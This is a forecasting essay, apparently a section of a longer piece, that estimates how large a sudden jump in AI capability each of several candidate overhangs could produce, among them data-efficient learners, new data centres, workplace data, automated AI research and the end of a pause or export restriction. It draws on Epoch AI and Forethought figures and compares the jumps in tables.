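The gap is disputed, because children also learn from what they see and touch. Dwarkesh puts a person's total input, including the senses, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, still far less than a frontier model gets. Another estimate, based on how fast retinal cells send signals, is that a 12-year-old has taken in about 15 times as much information through sight as a large open text collection contains. By that estimate, people have no advantage in data efficiency. But people born blind or deaf develop the same general intelligence as everyone else, so much of that sensory information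 can't be essential.

If a new method made each token 100,000 times as effective with no extra computing per token, a developer could train a much larger model on much less text. Effective compute would then rise 100,000-fold, equivalent to about 4.3 years of progress, if the scaling law holds that far outside the tested range.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects something at least as dramatic. He guesses that an AI with human-level ability and speed would need only about one gaming graphics chip, even for training, and 1,000 times less training compute than the language models of 2022. The largest of those took a few times 10²⁴ FLOP, so his guess is less than 1/100,000 of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI gives for Grok 4, the largest training run it knew of. He expects this AI to use a different kind of algorithm, closer to the brain's, and to arrive in perhaps five to 25 years. He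 thinks that zero to 30 person-years of research after its first impressive results might be enough to reach superintelligence.

The new method would cause both releases. Its timing might have little to do with the data centres, since Byrnes expects it to come from researchers working with toy models. If so, the hardware overhang would keep growing until the method arrived. However, AI companies hope to automate research first and then have the automated researchers solve data efficiency, which would tie this release to the fourth candidate below.

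Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have happened years earlier. He compares the missing insight to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought for more than 150 years when he wrote. He thinks an idea can be very hard to find and still be fairly simple. He expects language models to help with the search only as ordinary research tools.

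The best reason to doubt a jump of four years is that learning more from each example usually takes more computing. In one 2025 method, a model generates new documents related to the ones it already has. This recovered up to about 60 percent of the benefit of having 20 times as much unique text, but generating the documents took extra computing. If a human-like learner used 1,000 times as much computing on each token, the 100,000-fold gain would shrink to 100-fold, or a jump of 1.7 years. The jump would be smaller still if the method arrived as a series of partial improvements.

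### A steeper method and the data centres now being built

The hardware for the second candidate is arriving quickly. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, puts the future spending commitments of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at more than $3 trillion, with about $1.3 trillion for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. The total is a poor measure of new computing power because some of the leases run for 30 years and it includes purchases such as consumer devices and content licences.

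Actual spending is a better guide. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100s. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of these were running. The total sold had tripled during the year, so about 13 million of the 20 million were sold in 2025. According to Epoch AI, quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, chipmakers would sell the equivalent of another 33 million H100s in 2026, bringing the total to a little over 50 million.

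The leading labs use well under half of this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Lab | H100 equivalents in use | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
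| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These add up to 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the chips running. The other ten million were selecting posts for social media feeds, running smaller companies' models and doing many other jobs, so a lab that wanted them would have to outbid the current users. Rental prices for graphics chips rose about 30 percent in early 2026, which would be unlikely if many chips were idle.

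A lab has more slack in how it uses its own chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have done about 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, or 11 times as much as Grok 4 used. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the fivefold yearly trend implies a run about twice its size by December. OpenAI could therefore have done a run five or six times larger than the trend implied, but only by turning off its products and stopping all other research for three months.

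Suppose a new method gives a threefold gain at today's largest scale, and its advantage grows with compute as fast as the transformer's did over the LSTM. With five times as much compute, the method would give about a 5.6-fold gain. Releasing it together with the spare hardware would then give a 28-fold gain, compared with 15-fold if the separate gains simply multiplied. That is 1.2 years of progress instead of 1.0, so the method's growing advantage adds only about three months. It would matter much more if the hardware grew by several factors of ten before anyone found the method.

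Some signs suggest that steeper methods are still available. Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI cites a 2025 study in which better reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves. But it quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and not at large scale. Only large-scale tests can show for certain which innovations hold up, so more data centres should help labs find steeper methods as well as use them. The hardware and algorithm releases would then share a cause, because investors pay for the data centres partly in the hope that larger runs will work better.

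The hardware is also unlikely to arrive all at once. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and developers put each new one to work. The labs may soon run out of compute to take from others. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a fifth of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadrupled every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80 percent of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chipmakers could add to the total. There would then be less spare hardware for a steeper method to use than there is today.

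### Private, video and workplace data

Estimates of unused data are much rougher than estimates of chips, partly because much of the data people have in mind doesn't exist yet. Companies have plenty of finished spreadsheets but few recordings of how their staff made them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls this a shortage of coverage, meaning that the data doesn't show the relevant skills at all, and distinguishes it from shortages of quantity and quality.

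Such recordings could accumulate quickly. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job who record their screens and wear cameras on their heads. Within four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience per job.

If each person worked 640 hours in the four months and dealt with 2,000 words an hour, the recordings of one job would yield about 1.3 billion words. A thousand jobs would yield 1.3 trillion, which is small next to the tens of trillions of tokens that frontier models already train on. If the recordings added a tenth to the training data and were no better than ordinary text, the extra quantity would add about as much as two weeks of progress. A large jump would therefore have to come from new skills, or from the pictures and sounds in the recordings.

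Methods for learning from video are improving. Dreamer 4, a 2025 system, learned to play Minecraft by building a simulation of the game from 2,500 hours of recorded play and practising inside the simulation. It did much better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data. When its developers gave it mouse and keyboard records for only 100 of those hours, it still learned most of what a version given records for all 2,500 hours had learned about the effects of actions. That makes ordinary video more useful, since few videos come with such records.

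The evidence from robotics is less hopeful. Dwarkesh notes that millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended tasks, while a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm within hours. Expert data for office work also seems to teach fairly narrow skills. He says developers employ at least hundreds of experts for each skill they want to teach, including people who turn old documents into polished Word files.

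Access to private data is a separate problem, because AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Customers have good reason to want that promise, since their data may be their main advantage over competitors, and a model trained on it could pass that advantage on. Dwarkesh thinks that developers can easily copy skills from a rival's model by collecting its answers, so the data could also help the AI company's rivals.

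Forethought expects companies to share their data eventually. An AI company could offer more for the data, perhaps in shares, than the owner could earn from it. Or it could train a model that works only for that owner. In competitive industries, if a few companies agreed, the rest would face pressure to follow. But a chief executive might refuse just to keep running their own business, and staff might resist training their replacements.

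These releases would share causes with the other candidates. A more data-efficient learner would raise the value of every private archive at the same time, and the price AI companies would pay for it. But the data would probably come into use one contract and one job at a time, which is the main reason to doubt a general jump. A particular profession could still see a sudden jump when a large archive of its work became available.

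### Automated researchers on fixed hardware

If AI systems took over AI research, they might find much better methods for the chips that already exist. Those chips would then be a hardware overhang, but nobody knows how large, because nobody knows how good the methods could be. The release would begin at roughly the point Forethought calls parity, when a company could make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Forethought suggests that the two together might then make about ten times as much progress as the humans alone, because their strengths differ.

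Whether progress would accelerate after that depends on a number that researchers call r. It is the number of times the efficiency of AI methods doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and their output rises in proportion to their efficiency. On fixed hardware,

$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = 2^{1/r - 1}$

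Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1, in which case the process gradually dies out. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

Forethought examined whether a shortage of data would prevent the acceleration, and found two serious obstacles. One is that when AI systems invent a replacement for the transformer, they may understand it less well than they understand the transformer. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, posts and programs written by people, and no such material will exist for a new invention. AI systems could write the material themselves, but that takes time and computing.

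The other obstacle is that developers have improved data partly by collecting what human experts already know. Once models are better than those experts, they have to create better examples from scratch, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer. Forethought expects this to work but to be harder.

Forethought thinks these obstacles slow every step by about the same proportion, so they don't change whether the steps get shorter. It would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of the whole process. A shortage of data matters less, because researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

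Scale-dependent methods are a more serious threat, because researchers who can't get more hardware will miss much of their benefit. Forethought suggests that methods might improve half as fast if training compute were held constant, which would halve r. It accepts that this could very plausibly prevent an intelligence explosion, though it attributes the problem to a shortage of compute rather than data.

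The difference between the two kinds of slowdown is very large. Suppose r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes three months.

| Case | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|
| No obstacle | 19 months |
| Data problems make every step 50 percent longer | 28 months |
| Fixed training compute halves r to 0.6 | 43 years |

Forethought's optimism about data therefore depends on the handicap staying the same at every step. If better data became harder to make as the models improved, the effect would be more like a fall in r.

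Ho's review for Epoch AI makes the same objection about scale, and sets it against an error in the opposite direction. Many estimates of r assume that methods have improved threefold a year, but Ho's best guess is tenfold. Since r depends on the number of doublings, and the logarithm of ten is 2.1 times that of three, the higher figure should roughly double r. Halving it for scale dependence would bring it back to about where it started. (Ho thinks the upward correction could be larger, but also that research effort gets credit for gains that came from larger training runs.)

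Automated researchers could in principle get around the problem by finding methods with large benefits at today's scale. Ho suspects that such methods are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already. Some ideas also need large models first, as reasoning training probably did. Ho still puts the chance of methods improving by five orders of magnitude within a year at about 15 percent. That much progress would take about 4.3 years at the recent pace.

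Automated AI research could cause two of the other candidates. Forethought expects automated researchers to find a highly data-efficient learner, which would then master ordinary jobs from a few months of recordings. These would be steps in a sequence rather than three separate chances of a jump, so if automated research stalls, a data-efficient learner and the use of workplace data also become less likely.

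### The end of a pause or an export restriction

In a pause, the ban is the shared cause, and how much builds up depends on what the ban forbids. The earlier estimate for a five-year pause was a jump worth about one and three-quarter years, or about four months for each year of pause, if budgets stopped growing and methods improved at half their usual pace.

People who worry about a jump could reply that budgets might keep growing. A ban on large training runs would still let companies sell access to existing models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its compute for this in 2025. It could move those chips to training on the day the ban ended. If the world's AI compute tripled during a one-year pause, as it did in 2025, the jump would be worth about seven months.

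Several labs would also restart at the same time, and because each would be unsure how far the others intended to go, they might begin with the largest runs they could manage. A ban on large runs wouldn't stop the small-scale research that Byrnes thinks matters most, which is partly why he is pessimistic about existing efforts to delay advanced AI.

The counterargument is that the jump would still be smaller than the delay. A one-year pause followed by a seven-month jump would leave AI five months behind where it would otherwise have been, and people would have had a year to prepare. Companies might also buy fewer chips during a pause, since they buy many of them expecting better models. Pauses in other technologies have rarely ended in a quick catch-up.

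Governments could also avoid most of the jump by raising the limit gradually. If they let the largest permitted run grow fivefold a year after the ban, training compute would resume growing at its old rate, and companies could not immediately use all the extra chips for larger runs. Governments would have to keep enforcing the limit after the pause, when companies had the most to gain from breaking it. Companies would still start using the methods developed during the pause all at once.

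An export restriction is different because it moves chips from one country to another. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

If the restrictions ended and China's stock of compute rose to match America's, Chinese labs would have about seven times as much as they do now. That is worth about nine months of progress at the recent pace. The labs' methods and data would add little, because their models already use both, though methods that depend on scale would become more valuable. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, so the real gap in compute is probably less than sevenfold.

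A large jump is unlikely even for those labs, because chipmakers couldn't deliver so many chips at once and other buyers already want them. The global frontier might hardly move, because much of the computing power China gained would otherwise have gone to buyers elsewhere.

### The five candidates compared

The jumps in the table assume that effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year. All of the jumps are guesses, even where the figures behind them come from company records. Epoch AI estimates its chip counts from disclosures such as power capacity and sales, so they are less certain than the spending figures.

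| Candidate | Measured, or estimated from records | Guesses | Possible jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learner with human-like data efficiency | Tens to hundreds of trillions of training tokens for frontier models | A person's 200 million tokens; a 100,000-fold gain per token | 4.3 years, or 1.7 if each token takes 1,000 times as much computing |
| A steeper method and new data centres | Over $210 billion of capital spending in one quarter by four companies; 6.1 million H100 equivalents at five labs | Five times as much compute available for one run; a threefold gain from the method that grows like the transformer's | 1.2 years |
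| Private, video and workplace data | No total for the unused stock; 2,500 hours of video for Dreamer 4 | 1.3 trillion words from recording 1,000 jobs | Two weeks from quantity alone; unknown for new skills |
| Automated researchers on fixed hardware | Past growth in the efficiency of methods, with very wide margins | The value of r; a 15 percent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in a year | 4.3 years if that gain happens |
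| The end of a pause | World AI compute tripled in 2025 | Methods improve at half speed; companies may or may not keep buying chips | Four to seven months for each year of pause |
| The end of an export restriction | 72 percent of AI compute in the United States and 10 percent in China | China's stock rises to match America's | Nine months for Chinese labs; little for the global frontier |
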